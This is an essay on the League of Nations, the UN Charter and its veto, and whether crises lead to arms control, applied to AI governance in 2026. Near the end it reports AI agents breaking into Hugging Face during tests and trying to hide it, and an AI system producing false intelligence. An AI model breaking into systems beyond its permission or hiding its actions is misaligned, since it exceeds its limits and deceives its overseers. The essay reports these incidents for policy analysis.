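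Maiolo and Robson think that American absence hardly mattered, because American foundations paid for much of the League's technical work and Wall Street banks provided 42 percent of the money for its loan schemes. That shows American influence over finance, but this influence did not help with the oil embargo. Still, even if the United States had joined on Lodge's terms, it might have acted much as it did. Hoover would probably still have opposed sanctions on Japan, and the Congress of 1935, which was passing laws to keep the country out of foreign wars, would have been free to refuse force. Fifteen years of membership might have changed American opinion, though a Senate vote to join in 1920 would not have guaranteed it.

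The British diplomat Gladwyn Jebb, who later helped to plan the United Nations, thought the League system was "about as perfect as the human mind could derive", as quoted in a research note on the UN Charter by van der Merwe and Hadshar. He said it did not work because the great powers could not agree on certain essential things, and that no international machine would work until they did.

In *The Twenty Years' Crisis* (1939), the former British diplomat E. H. Carr argued that the League's supporters mistook the interests of satisfied countries for a common interest in peace. Britain and France wanted to keep what they had in 1919, while Germany, Italy and Japan wanted more. Maiolo and Robson go further and call the League a near-total security success by its own standards, because they think its purpose was to preserve the victors' dominance. The conflict of interests helps explain why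 the dissatisfied powers left, but not why Britain and France, which gained most from the settlement, did so little to defend it in 1935.

It is more useful to ask what governments risked by acting than to say they lacked the will, which can be said afterwards of any government that did not act. Acting over Manchuria might have meant a naval war on the far side of the world during an economic collapse. Acting over Ethiopia would probably have meant war with Italy, a much weaker country, and would have lost Britain and France a possible ally against Germany. If they had been willing to accept that, an oil embargo or the closure of the Suez Canal would probably have stopped the invasion, even under the existing rules and without American membership. Of the changes that the League's own members could have made, a willingness to accept those risks seems the most likely to have altered a result.

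The Depression may have contributed more to the League's failure than any decision in Geneva. The Nazi party won under 3 percent of the German vote in 1928 and 37 percent in July 1932, after mass unemployment set in. In Japan, falling exports discredited civilian politicians and strengthened officers who wanted an empire. Maiolo and Robson add that the gold standard, which tied currencies to gold, had restrained military budgets in the 1920s. Britain abandoned it on 21 September 1931, the day China appealed to the League, and many other countries followed.

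Without the Depression, Hitler would probably not have become chancellor in 1933, and the Disarmament Conference would have had a much better chance of success. But the Depression explains why the League faced such hard cases more than why its members handled them badly. It also led less directly to Italy's attack on Ethiopia, since Mussolini had been in power since 1922 and had long wanted a larger African empire.

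### The technical work

The League did better at work that did not require confronting a great power. Its health office in Singapore, opened in 1925, gathered reports of plague, cholera and smallpox from ports across Asia and sent out weekly bulletins. The Norwegian explorer Fridtjof Nansen, the League's commissioner for refugees, created an identity document that let stateless people cross borders, and more than fifty governments eventually recognised it. Pedersen points out that the World Health Organization grew out of the League's health body. Jackson and O'Malley (2019) write that the United Nations also "quietly assimilated" many of the League's other bodies and experts.

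Drug control went furthest towards a system of limits. Under a 1931 convention, governments estimated how much morphine, heroin and cocaine their countries needed for medicine and science each year, and factories could make only enough to meet those needs. A permanent board compared the reported figures and could call for a halt in exports to a country that imported too much. The United States took part without joining the League. Legal overproduction fell sharply, although traffickers responded by setting up secret factories.

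A chip registry for AI would resemble the drug conventions' system, since it would also count a product that a few companies make. The conventions are evidence that states can run such a registry, but not that rivals would accept limits on chips, because governments did not expect a larger supply of morphine to give them a decisive advantage over their rivals.

Maiolo and Robson warn against treating the League's technical work as neutral. In 1922 Austria had to cut food subsidies, pensions and its civil service, and accept outside supervision of its finances, to get a League-arranged loan. Some of the technical cooperation went smoothly because strong countries set the terms and weak ones had little choice.

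Working together on technical problems did not make governments more peaceful. Japan kept cooperating with the League's health and drug-control bodies until late 1938, more than a year after it began a full-scale war against China.

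## What the United Nations changed, and in what sense it succeeded

The American and British officials who planned the United Nations kept most of the League's structure, with an assembly of all members, a small council for crises, a secretariat and a court. But they gave the council more power. The League's Council could usually only advise, whereas the UN Security Council can order every member state to act, unless one of its five permanent members votes against it. Those five are the United States, Russia (until 1991 the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China.

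### The Charter and the Covenant

The table compares the Charter of 1945, as it appears on the United Nations website, with UN Geneva's *Covenant of the League of Nations*.

| Subject | League Covenant | UN Charter |
|---|---|---|
| Going to war | Articles 12 and 15: lawful in some cases, after an inquiry and a three-month wait | Articles 2, 42 and 51: unlawful, except in self-defence or with the Council's authority |
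| Council voting | Article 5: every member present must agree, with some exceptions | Article 27: nine votes out of 15 (at first seven out of 11), with no permanent member against |
| Effect of Council decisions | Articles 10 and 16: the Council advises or recommends | Article 25: members must "accept and carry out" its decisions |
| Economic sanctions | Article 16: total and automatic | Articles 39 and 41: the Council decides whether to impose them, and which |
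| Armed force | Article 16: the Council recommends what each member should send | Articles 42 and 43: the Council acts, with forces that members have promised in advance |
| Leaving | Article 1: two years' notice | No provision |
| Expulsion | Article 16: all other Council members must agree | Article 6: the Assembly decides, but only if the Security Council recommends it |

The League Covenant's automatic sanctions were stricter on paper than the UN Charter's, but in practice each government decided for itself whether they applied. Under the Charter, sanctions become mandatory for all members only when the Security Council votes to require them. Each permanent member can veto that decision, so it can never be legally required to punish a state it wants to protect, including itself.

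The military clauses were the boldest change, and governments never carried them out. Article 43 committed members to make troops available to the Security Council, but only under special agreements that each state would negotiate and ratify later. The chiefs of staff of the five permanent members would direct these forces through a Military Staff Committee. In a speech reproduced in *United States of America*, an American delegate complained that four of the five had proposed principles for the agreements in April 1946, while the Soviet Union waited until September. The Soviet Union wanted all five to contribute equal forces, but the United States wanted each to send what it was best able to provide, which would have meant that most of the ships and aircraft were American.

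They never settled this, and the committee was effectively defunct by 1948, according to van der Merwe and Hadshar. UN military operations have depended on governments that volunteer ever since. Either the Council authorises them to fight, or they lend it peacekeepers for a particular mission. The Charter does not mention peacekeeping.

### How the great powers got their veto

Leo Pasvolsky, a State Department official, began planning for a new international body in 1939, but the work became serious only in 1942. A subcommittee met 45 times in nine months and gave President Roosevelt a first draft in March 1943. This account comes from a research note by Van der Merwe and Hadshar for Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The note is based on 20 hours of work and draws mainly on Stephen Schlesinger's *Act of Creation* (2003) and a 2020 study of the British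 Foreign Office by Ehrhardt.

Van der Merwe and Hadshar's note makes two claims about the veto that are wrong or too strong. They write that the American draft of 29 December 1943 already included a veto for the four main allies. According to James (2024), in *The San Francisco Conference and the Evitable UN Vetoes*, the draft still left open whether decisions on force would need the agreement of all four or only a three-quarters vote. They also write that Congress kept the United States out of the League for lack of a veto. But the Covenant gave every Council member a veto over most decisions, and Senator Lodge mainly objected to the duty to defend other members under Article 10.

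In the autumn of 1944, diplomats from the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and China agreed on most of a draft charter at Dumbarton Oaks, an estate in Washington. All four governments wanted a veto, but they disagreed about whether a permanent member could use it in a dispute to which it was a party. The Soviet Union insisted that it could. James points out that the Soviet Union expected to have no friends on the Security Council, and that Stalin still resented the League's expulsion of the Soviet Union for attacking Finland. American officials at first opposed this demand, but by January 1945 Roosevelt was worrying about what would happen if the Council took up a dispute between the United States and Mexico and the Americans could not vote.

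At Yalta in February 1945, the three main leaders compromised. A party to a dispute would have to abstain when the Council voted on a peaceful settlement, but it could vote on sanctions and force, so a permanent member could veto them. This is still the rule in Article 27, though permanent members have not always abstained when they should have.

Fifty governments sent delegates to San Francisco that April to finish the Charter, and many of the smaller ones attacked the veto. Herbert Evatt of Australia suggested requiring three vetoes to defeat a motion. He could accept a veto over military action, because the great powers would do most of the fighting, but he objected to "a veto on a talking match". The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, then claimed a veto even over what the Council could discuss. An American envoy raised this with Stalin in Moscow on 6 June, and Stalin gave way.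 The US secretary of state, Edward Stettinius, believed the conference would otherwise have failed.

The great powers conceded little else. Senator Tom Connally, an American delegate, ripped up a copy of the draft Charter in front of the other delegates and told them that defeating the veto would mean tearing up the Charter. A committee approved the veto by 30 votes to 2, with 15 abstentions. New Zealand's delegate later said that his country "had accepted the Charter under pressure", according to a record at the National Library of New Zealand.

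James argues that the number of vetoes could have been different. France at first signalled that it would not take a permanent seat, Roosevelt considered giving one to Brazil, and Stalin would have preferred only two. But James thinks there would have been no United Nations unless the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union each had a veto. Van der Merwe and Hadshar also consider the veto close to inevitable and the French seat a matter of chance, but they and James both rely on Schlesinger for the account of France, so their agreement on it is not independent confirmation. The American Historical Association likewise doubted that any of the five permanent members would have ratified a Charter that let the Council impose sanctions on them.

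The great powers joined a body that could give orders to everyone else but could not act against them, and this protection gives them a reason to stay. In January 1950 the Soviet Union began to boycott the Council because the Chinese Nationalists still held China's seat after losing the civil war. While it was away, the Council backed the defence of South Korea. James notes that the Charter's wording left it unclear whether an absent member could block a decision, but the other members acted as though it could not. The Soviet Union returned in August and resumed using its veto.

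The veto is a better explanation for why the great powers joined than for why so few states have left. Iraq, which had no veto, remained a member even after the Security Council authorised a war against it in 1990. Membership brings recognition as a state, a vote in the General Assembly and a place to complain, and governments without a veto have evidently found these worth keeping.

### Winning over the Senate

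Roosevelt had watched Woodrow Wilson lose the League treaty in the Senate, so he involved Republicans early. The party endorsed American membership of a postwar organisation in September 1943, as *How was the United Nations formed after World War Two* recounts, and both houses of Congress then passed resolutions in favour. In January 1945 Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a leading Republican and former isolationist, gave the Dumbarton Oaks plan qualified support. Roosevelt made him a delegate to San Francisco, along with two other Republicans.

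The State Department also ran its first large publicity campaign. Haynes and Ignatieff report in *Mobilizing Public Support for the United Nations* that the department distributed more than two million publications, held 335 meetings with leaders of private organisations and sent a short film to more than 16,000 cinemas. Senator Robert Taft called this "nation-wide propaganda" and suggested that the campaign broke a law against spending public money to influence Congress.

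The share of Americans who had heard of Dumbarton Oaks rose from 43 percent in December 1944 to 60 percent in March 1945, and support for the San Francisco conference rose from 60 percent in January to 80 percent after Yalta. Van der Merwe and Hadshar take these figures from Schlesinger. Haynes and Ignatieff, using State Department records, also put awareness at 60 percent and report that 81 percent wanted to join a world organisation with police power. By July nearly two-thirds approved of Senate ratification and only 3 percent opposed it, according to Seton Hall University's *The Context for UNA-USA Programs and Activities*.

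The campaign reached a lot of people, but these figures don't measure how many it persuaded. The share who wanted to join was larger than the share who had heard of the plan. Many people must therefore have supported the general idea without knowing the details. Pearl Harbor and four years of war had probably done more to change their minds than the pamphlets.

The US Senate approved the Charter on 28 July 1945 by 89 votes to 2. The Southland Times' *Charter Ratified by U.S. Senate* (1945) reported that the majority included 53 Democrats and 35 Republicans. Haynes and Ignatieff credit the State Department's leadership for the Charter's approval. They find no evidence that the Senate rejected the League Covenant but approved the Charter because of differences between the two documents.

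The veto let an American president block any order to fight. The Nelson Evening Mail's *Charter Ratified* (1945) reports that during the Senate debate President Truman decided to ask Congress to approve any agreement to supply troops. The veto and this decision met most of Lodge's objection to the League. Truman later wrote that the Senate would not have passed any arrangement without a veto. Lodge's grandson, by then a senator himself, said that his grandfather would have approved of the Charter.

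The delegates signed the Charter on 26 June 1945, three weeks before the first atomic test and six weeks before the bombing of Hiroshima. Truman learned about the bomb programme shortly before the conference opened, but most of the delegates knew nothing about it. The planners of the United Nations were responding to two world wars and the failure of the League, so its founding is not an example of states responding to nuclear weapons. Truman ratified the Charter on 8 August, two days after Hiroshima, but its text had been fixed since June.

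### Survival and membership

People who call the United Nations a success may mean that it survived, kept almost every state as a member, prevented war between great powers, or stopped wars in general. The evidence for these claims differs a great deal.

The United Nations has survived, but institutions can continue after they stop being useful. Its Military Staff Committee, for example, still meets regularly, although it has never had forces to command.

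A shortage of money now threatens the UN more immediately than the departure of members. By the end of 2025, members owed the regular budget a record $1.57 billion. The United States, which is supposed to pay 22 percent of that budget, had paid nothing towards it that year. In January 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres warned of "imminent financial collapse" and said that cash could run out by July. Part of the problem was a rule that required the UN to credit members for unspent money, even if they had never paid it in. The UN stayed open, and its talks on autonomous weapons continued in Geneva that November, but it had already cut thousands of posts.

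Under Article 19 of the Charter, a member that owes two full years of contributions loses its vote in the General Assembly. It does not lose its seat or vote in the Security Council, so a permanent member could stop paying and keep its veto.

The UN has done far better on membership than the League, which had 58 members at its peak. The UN has 193, and only Indonesia has ever left, in January 1965, and it returned the following year. Much of the growth came from decolonisation, which created dozens of new states that wanted recognition. Membership also requires little of most governments, since General Assembly resolutions on war and peace do not bind them.

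Great powers have been less committed to the parts of the UN system where they have no veto. In January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international organisations, nearly half of them UN bodies, but kept its seat on the Security Council.

### Stopping wars

The UN has not stopped wars in general. Researchers at Uppsala University counted 61 armed conflicts involving at least one state in 2024, more than in any other year since 1946. The UN does better at keeping a peace that the fighters have already accepted. Political scientists who compare civil wars mostly find that fighting resumes less often where peacekeepers are present, even though the UN tends to send them to difficult cases. But peacekeepers did not stop the genocide in Rwanda in 1994 or the massacre at Srebrenica the next year.

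The Council's response to invasions has depended mainly on who the attacker was.

| Attack | Security Council | Result |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea on South Korea, 1950 | Recommended that members help the South, during the Soviet boycott | An American-led force saved the South but also had to fight China |
| Israel, Britain and France on Egypt, 1956 | Britain and France vetoed a call for Israel to withdraw | All three withdrew under American pressure |
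| Soviet Union on Hungary, 1956 | The Soviet Union vetoed a call for it to withdraw | Soviet troops crushed the uprising and stayed |
| Iraq on Kuwait, 1990 | Imposed sanctions, then authorised force | An American-led coalition drove Iraq out in 1991 |
| Russia on Ukraine, 2022 | Russia vetoed a resolution condemning the invasion | Russia ignored the Assembly's demand to withdraw |

The Suez and Hungarian crises happened at the same time and went through the same UN procedure. After Britain and France vetoed resolutions on Suez and the Soviet Union vetoed one on Hungary, the Security Council called emergency sessions of the General Assembly. They could not block these sessions because the veto does not apply to procedural votes. In both cases, a large majority of the Assembly voted to call for the withdrawal of foreign troops.

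The UN's procedure was useful only where a stronger country was prepared to act. Britain stopped fighting in Egypt largely because the United States refused to support the pound until it did. The Assembly also created the first armed UN peacekeeping force, which made it easier for the British and French to leave without admitting defeat. No one was willing to put similar pressure on the Soviet Union, because that would have risked a third world war.

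The Assembly acted the same way over Ukraine. In March 2022 it demanded a Russian withdrawal by 141 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions, and Russia fought on. Norway had argued after Russia's veto in the Security Council that a party to the conflict should have abstained, but the Council could not make Russia do so. The UN's most practical achievement in the war was a deal it negotiated alongside Turkey, which let Ukraine export about 33 million tonnes of food by sea before Russia left the deal in July 2023. Russia had agreed to it partly in return for help with its own food and fertiliser exports.

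### Why the great powers have not fought each other

The usual case for the UN's success, as given by the Truman Library Institute, is that there has not been another world war. A rough calculation shows how surprising this is. Great powers fought each other in seven wars between 1815 and 1945, counting the Crimean War, the wars of 1859, 1866 and 1870 in Europe, the Russo-Japanese War and the two world wars. If such wars started at random at the same average rate, the chance of having none in the 81 years since 1945 would be about 1 percent. Counting only the two world wars, the chance would be about 29 percent.

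So luck could easily explain the absence of a third world war. A complete absence of war between great powers would be hard to explain that way, but China and the United States fought each other in Korea from late 1950 to 1953. China was poor and had no nuclear weapons, but the American-led force could not make it back down without risking a much larger war. If that counts as a great-power war, the chance of at most one since 1945 by luck is about 7 percent. Something probably changed, though the evidence is weaker than people often assume.

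The United Nations and the atomic bomb both date from 1945, so we cannot separate their effects by timing. Nuclear deterrence best explains why the United States and the Soviet Union never went to war with each other. Their interests conflicted across the world and they traded little, but from the 1960s each could destroy the other. Deterrence explains the early years less well, because the Soviet Union had no bomb until 1949 and exhaustion after the Second World War may have mattered just as much. American nuclear weapons also did not keep China out of the Korean War.

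American power better explains the peace among other strong countries. The United States kept troops in West Germany and Japan and promised to defend them, so they had less reason to build large forces that would have frightened their neighbours. The United States could also restrain its allies, as it did at Suez. None of this explains the peace between the United States and the Soviet Union.

Trade is a weaker explanation. It probably helped reconcile France and Germany, and it may now make war between the United States and China less attractive. But Britain and Germany were important trading partners when they went to war in 1914, and the Cold War superpowers hardly traded with each other.

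The UN has sometimes helped great powers step back from a confrontation. The day after Brezhnev's 1973 threat to intervene in Egypt, the Security Council agreed to send a peacekeeping force that excluded troops from all five permanent members. This gave Egypt some of the help it had asked for, without Soviet or American soldiers. The United States had also warned Moscow by putting its nuclear forces on alert, so the UN force was not the only reason the two powers stepped back.

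Deterrence and American power probably did much more than the UN to prevent a great-power war. The Security Council depends on its permanent members, so a war between them would probably have destroyed it, as the Second World War finished off the League. The UN may therefore owe its survival to peace among the great powers more than it contributed to that peace.

### A veto in an AI organisation

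An international AI organisation could offer the leading AI states the same terms, giving the United States and China each a veto over penalties. Both would find it easier to join, and other governments would have a reason to join a body that included them. But the organisation could not enforce its rules against either country. The Korea Times estimates that the two have about nine-tenths of the world's AI computing capacity, so enforcement would cover only about a tenth of it.

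The value of such an organisation depends on which danger it is meant to reduce. If the main risk is that AI weapons or dangerous models spread to smaller states and armed groups, a body jointly controlled by the United States and China could do a lot, much as the Security Council could act against Iraq. If the main risk comes from the race between American and Chinese developers, the veto would protect the two governments whose behaviour matters most. An agreement between them would then depend on each being able to detect cheating and respond, with the organisation helping to supply the evidence.

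The San Francisco compromise suggests a way to limit the damage. Evatt distinguished between a veto on force and a veto on talking. An AI treaty could similarly let the United States and China block sanctions, but let inspectors report their findings without a vote. That would be a weaker veto than the one in the MIRI draft, and both countries would still have reason to resist it. Stalin gave up little when he let the Council discuss Soviet conduct, but an inspector's report on a secret training run could reveal what a government had managed to hide.

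An AI treaty that named its veto holders would also be hard to change. Every permanent member must ratify an amendment to the UN Charter, so any of them can block a change to the veto. Governments have amended the Charter five times, always to accommodate a larger membership and never to alter the veto. China's seat passed to the Communist government in 1971 and the Soviet Union's to Russia two decades later. The list of five countries has otherwise stayed the same since 1945, while leadership in AI could change much faster.

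Each year the IAEA's board chooses some of its members from the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, which is a more flexible model than naming permanent members in a statute. The chosen members have no veto, however, and the United States and China might refuse to join an AI organisation on the same terms.

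## Whether crises produce cooperation, and whether AI incidents have

Governments founded the League and the United Nations after world wars, and some people expect a serious AI accident to produce an AI treaty in a similar way. They claim that a shock makes leaders accept limits they previously refused. To prove this, one must show that an agreement followed a crisis, that leaders had refused its limits earlier, and that the crisis changed their minds.

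Whether a crisis produces cooperation also depends on circumstances. People must be able to see what went wrong, and the governments must survive with someone still able to negotiate. It helps if diplomats have already drafted a plan, because frightened leaders have little time to invent one. The rivals must also interpret the danger the same way. If one government decides that a technology is too dangerous and the other decides that it needs more of it, the crisis will divide them further.

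### The Cuban Missile Crisis and the test ban

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 fits the claim that crises produce cooperation better than any other Cold War case. On 28 October, the day Nikita Khrushchev agreed to remove Soviet nuclear missiles from Cuba, President Kennedy wrote to him that they should give priority to a ban on nuclear tests. According to the Nuclear Museum, Glenn Seaborg, who headed the US Atomic Energy Commission, recalled that the crisis left Kennedy "more passionately devoted to arms control than any president I have known".

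Kennedy had wanted a test ban before the crisis, so Khrushchev's change of position is stronger evidence of the crisis's effect. On 27 August 1962, seven weeks before the crisis began, the United States and Britain offered a treaty that banned all tests except those underground, and the Soviet Union rejected it. In July 1963 Khrushchev said he would accept such a treaty. The text the three governments signed that August was based on the 1962 draft.

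Almost a year passed between the refusal and the acceptance, and the crisis was one of several events in that time. The nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests in 1962, and people in many countries protested about the fallout, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. The superpowers had just finished large series of tests, which made it easier for them to stop. The Soviet Union was also quarrelling openly with China, and the treaty might hinder China, which had not yet tested a bomb.

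The negotiations also predated the crisis. The three governments had been trying to agree on a complete ban since 1958, according to the National Security Archive, so by 1962 they had drafts and years of technical argument to work from. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* recounts that Khrushchev dropped his absolute opposition to inspections in December 1962, but that the dispute over their number ended only when the negotiators left underground tests out of the ban.

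That also meant the treaty required little of either superpower, and Teaching American History's *Limited Test Ban Treaty* points out that neither tried to negotiate disarmament after the crisis. The crisis probably helped Khrushchev to accept a limit he had previously refused, but that limit let both arms programmes continue.

### Crises that led nowhere

People remember the Cuban missile crisis as a cause of cooperation partly because an agreement followed it. The record is less encouraging if we list the shocks first and then check what followed each one.

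| Shock | What governments did about limits |
|---|---|
| First Soviet atomic test, August 1949 | Agreed on none; the United States decided to develop the hydrogen bomb |
| Soviet forces shoot down an American spy plane, May 1960 | A summit in Paris collapsed and the test-ban talks stalled |
| Berlin crisis, 1961 | The Soviet Union ended a pause in nuclear testing of almost three years |
| Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962 | Agreed on the hotline and the partial test ban within ten months |
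| India's first nuclear test, May 1974 | Seven supplier countries began to coordinate their nuclear export controls in 1975 |
| Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, December 1979 | President Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote on SALT II |
| War scare, autumn 1983 | The Soviet Union left the missile talks; they resumed in 1985 |

New limits followed within two years in only two of these seven cases, and the export controls of 1975 mainly restricted other countries. The list leaves out many lesser crises and is not a random sample. Still, it shows that a shock can break up talks as well as help them. In the spring of 1960, for example, the test-ban negotiators had seemed close to an agreement.

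The Soviet test of 1949 is the closest of these cases to a sudden advance in AI, because it frightened Americans by showing that a rival had caught up. That October, a panel of scientists advising the Atomic Energy Commission recommended against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Two of the panel's members, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought existing instruments would probably detect a test if someone broke the pledge, even without inspectors.

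President Truman asked his advisers whether the Soviet Union could build a hydrogen bomb. When they said yes, he concluded that he had no choice but to proceed, and he announced the American programme on 31 January 1950. The United States tested its first hydrogen device in 1952, and the Soviet Union followed within a few years. The cause of the alarm was clear and a plan for restraint existed, but Truman saw the danger as falling behind.

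### The 1983 war scare

In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board. In November NATO officers practised the procedures for using nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and the Soviet military put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. An American intelligence review in 1990 concluded that the United States might have brought relations close to disaster without realising it. The historian Simon Miles disagrees in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), arguing that Soviet leaders did not think NATO was about to attack.

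There is good evidence that the scare affected President Reagan. That November he wrote in his diary that the Soviets were so afraid of attack that someone ought to tell them America didn't intend one. In January 1984 he gave a notably more conciliatory speech.

The link to the 1987 INF Treaty is much weaker. Reagan had proposed in 1981 that both superpowers give up their land-based intermediate-range missiles, so he did not need a scare to accept that limit. The Soviet Union refused, and changed its position only under Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985. The scare may have made Reagan more willing to trust Gorbachev, but a treaty that came four years later and depended on a new Soviet leader is poor evidence that fear produces agreement.

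Some near misses cannot change policy because no one hears about them. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites wrongly indicated that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning false. The public learned of the incident only in the 1990s.

### Chernobyl and Covid-19

Chernobyl led to a much quicker response. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government admitted the accident two days later, after a Swedish power station detected the fallout. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted two conventions, one on reporting nuclear accidents and one on helping the countries affected.

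Conditions for agreement were unusually good. The drafters had voluntary guidelines to work from, and anyone with a radiation detector could detect the problem. Gorbachev himself called for an early-warning system in May because he had a reputation to repair. The convention also did not require countries to report accidents with nuclear weapons.

Governments moved more slowly on the safety of the reactors themselves, adopting a convention only in 1994. It relies on countries reviewing one another's reports rather than on inspections. Other nuclear accidents led to less cooperation. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 led to no treaty. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, Switzerland proposed a binding amendment on reactor safety, but governments adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

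Covid-19 was a far larger shock than Chernobyl. About 30 people died in the first months after Chernobyl, though later cancers killed more, while the World Health Organization (WHO) estimates that the pandemic caused almost 15 million extra deaths in its first two years. WHO's members strengthened the existing International Health Regulations in 2024. The separate Pandemic Agreement took more than three years of talks, according to the IISD, a research institute that follows treaty negotiations. A committee approved it on 19 May 2025 by 124 votes to none, while 11 countries, including Russia, Italy and Iran, abstained. The World Health Assembly adopted it the next day.

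No country has yet joined the WHO Pandemic Agreement, because it cannot open for signature until governments finish an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens. Rich countries want samples and genetic data quickly, but resist enforceable contracts that would oblige companies to share the vaccines they make from them, according to Hindustan Times' *WHO's pandemic pact paralysed over pathogen sharing*. Poorer countries do not want to hand over the data without such a guarantee. Governments missed a deadline in May 2026, and the new one is May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Even if governments meet it, more than seven years will have passed since WHO declared the COVID-19 emergency, and 60 countries will still have to ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

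The United States did not endorse the agreement (Euronews, 2026) and completed its withdrawal from WHO on 22 January 2026. CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) attributes the decision to WHO's "mishandling" of the pandemic and political influence from its member states. WHO disputes this. The pandemic led most members to negotiate, but it also gave the United States its stated reason to leave.

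### What broader studies find

Researchers have compared larger numbers of shocks, but none has tested this exact claim. *The Initiation and Termination of Enduring Rivalries* (Goertz and Diehl, 1995) found that a major upheaval, such as a world war or a civil war, preceded almost every beginning and almost every end of a long rivalry between states. Shocks seem to make change possible without determining whether relations improve or worsen. Most of the shocks in the study were also much larger than a near miss.

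Russell Leng's *When Will They Ever Learn?* (1983) followed six pairs of evenly matched states through three crises each. A government that did badly in one crisis tended to bargain more coercively in the next, much as the Soviet Union armed itself after the Cuban missile crisis. Ilan Kelman's *Disaster Diplomacy* (2012) looks mostly at natural disasters and finds that they can speed up diplomacy already under way but do not create it. His cases mostly involve less powerful rivals, but the pattern fits the test ban and Chernobyl.

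### AI incidents and diplomacy in 2026

At the start of 2026, the United States and China had not held official talks on AI since a meeting in Geneva in May 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times, the Chinese delegation there treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls. The Trump administration then showed little interest in continuing the talks.

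That changed when Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model that is exceptionally good at breaking into computer systems. Officials told the newspaper that alarm in both capitals had prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel. In May Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing to start government talks on AI, but they committed to nothing beyond meeting.

Mythos was a demonstration of ability, like the Soviet test of 1949, rather than an accident like Chernobyl. Daniel Remler, a former State Department official who attended the Geneva talks, said that many Chinese technologists were impressed "to the point of despair". People who feel that way may want to talk about the danger, but they also want to catch up.

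Another incident that spring was closer to the Cuban missile crisis. War on the Rocks reports that, while American forces were fighting Iran, an AI system produced false intelligence that came close to setting off a war with China. But the officials who spoke to the Los Angeles Times gave Mythos as the reason for the renewed talks.

Over the summer, several companies disclosed that their models had got into outside computer systems during tests. In one case, VOA reports, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and tried to hide what they had done. Anthropic reported four cases and Meta one, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

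These incidents affected diplomacy. The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports* reports that stories about rogue agents reached the agenda for Xi's visit to Washington. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Reuters that China was worried about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough, and that both governments wanted to be able to manage a cross-border crisis. In the same report, carried by ThePrint, employees of leading American laboratories called for "pacing the frontier". Some company heads, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, also suggested slowing down. These appeals put pressure on governments but were not binding on any company.

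Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Trump wrote beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. The two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. They are almost identical, but the American one uses Trump's term "super intelligence" for AI. Neither text defines an incident or sets a date for the channel to open.

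Five days later Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls it Washington's answer to the summer's safety failures. The companies promised four layers of checks:

- internal controls on what their models can do, including controls to stop them from hacking other systems
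- an internal team to make sure that those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent board members to oversee the rest

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. The accord leaves room for later laws, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing. None of the four layers requires a company to train its models more slowly. Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start".

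The United States and China were still setting up the incident channel on 11 November, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who also expected them to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). On 19 November Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and, by Bessent's account, agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this will work.

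| Date in 2026 | Who made the commitment | What they undertook to do |
|---|---|---|
| May | United States and China | Start government talks on AI |
| September, after the summit | United States and China | Hold another exchange by November and set up an incident channel |
| 29 September | Six American companies, with Trump | Run controls and audits on their own models |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi, according to Bessent | Keep a human involved in major military operations |

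None of these commitments is legally enforceable. But the alarm over Mythos and the summer incidents seem to have brought two governments to talks that one had dismissed and the other had neglected, which is evidence that AI incidents can produce dialogue. There is no sign so far that they have made either government accept a limit on frontier development.

The rogue-agent stories began in about July, so by December the two governments had had roughly as much time as the drafters of the Chernobyl conventions, but they had less to build on. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to test models and define thresholds, support from the leaders "produces a channel rather than a process". A limit on training has even less groundwork behind it. The MIRI draft and others like it exist, but neither government has proposed one, whereas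 the test ban that Khrushchev accepted had been an official American and British proposal.

### Waiting for a worse accident

Some advocates think a more frightening accident would produce the cooperation that these incidents have not. The most serious objection is that such an accident might leave no one to negotiate. Every nuclear crisis so far has ended without a nuclear war, so the historical evidence covers only how governments behave after crises they survived. As an illustration, if governments needed three serious AI accidents before they would accept a limit, and each had a 10 percent chance of being irrecoverable, the chance of at least one irrecoverable accident would be about 27 percent. The summer's incidents show that warnings can come before a catastrophe, but the Hugging Face agents' attempt to hide their activity suggests that people may miss some warnings.

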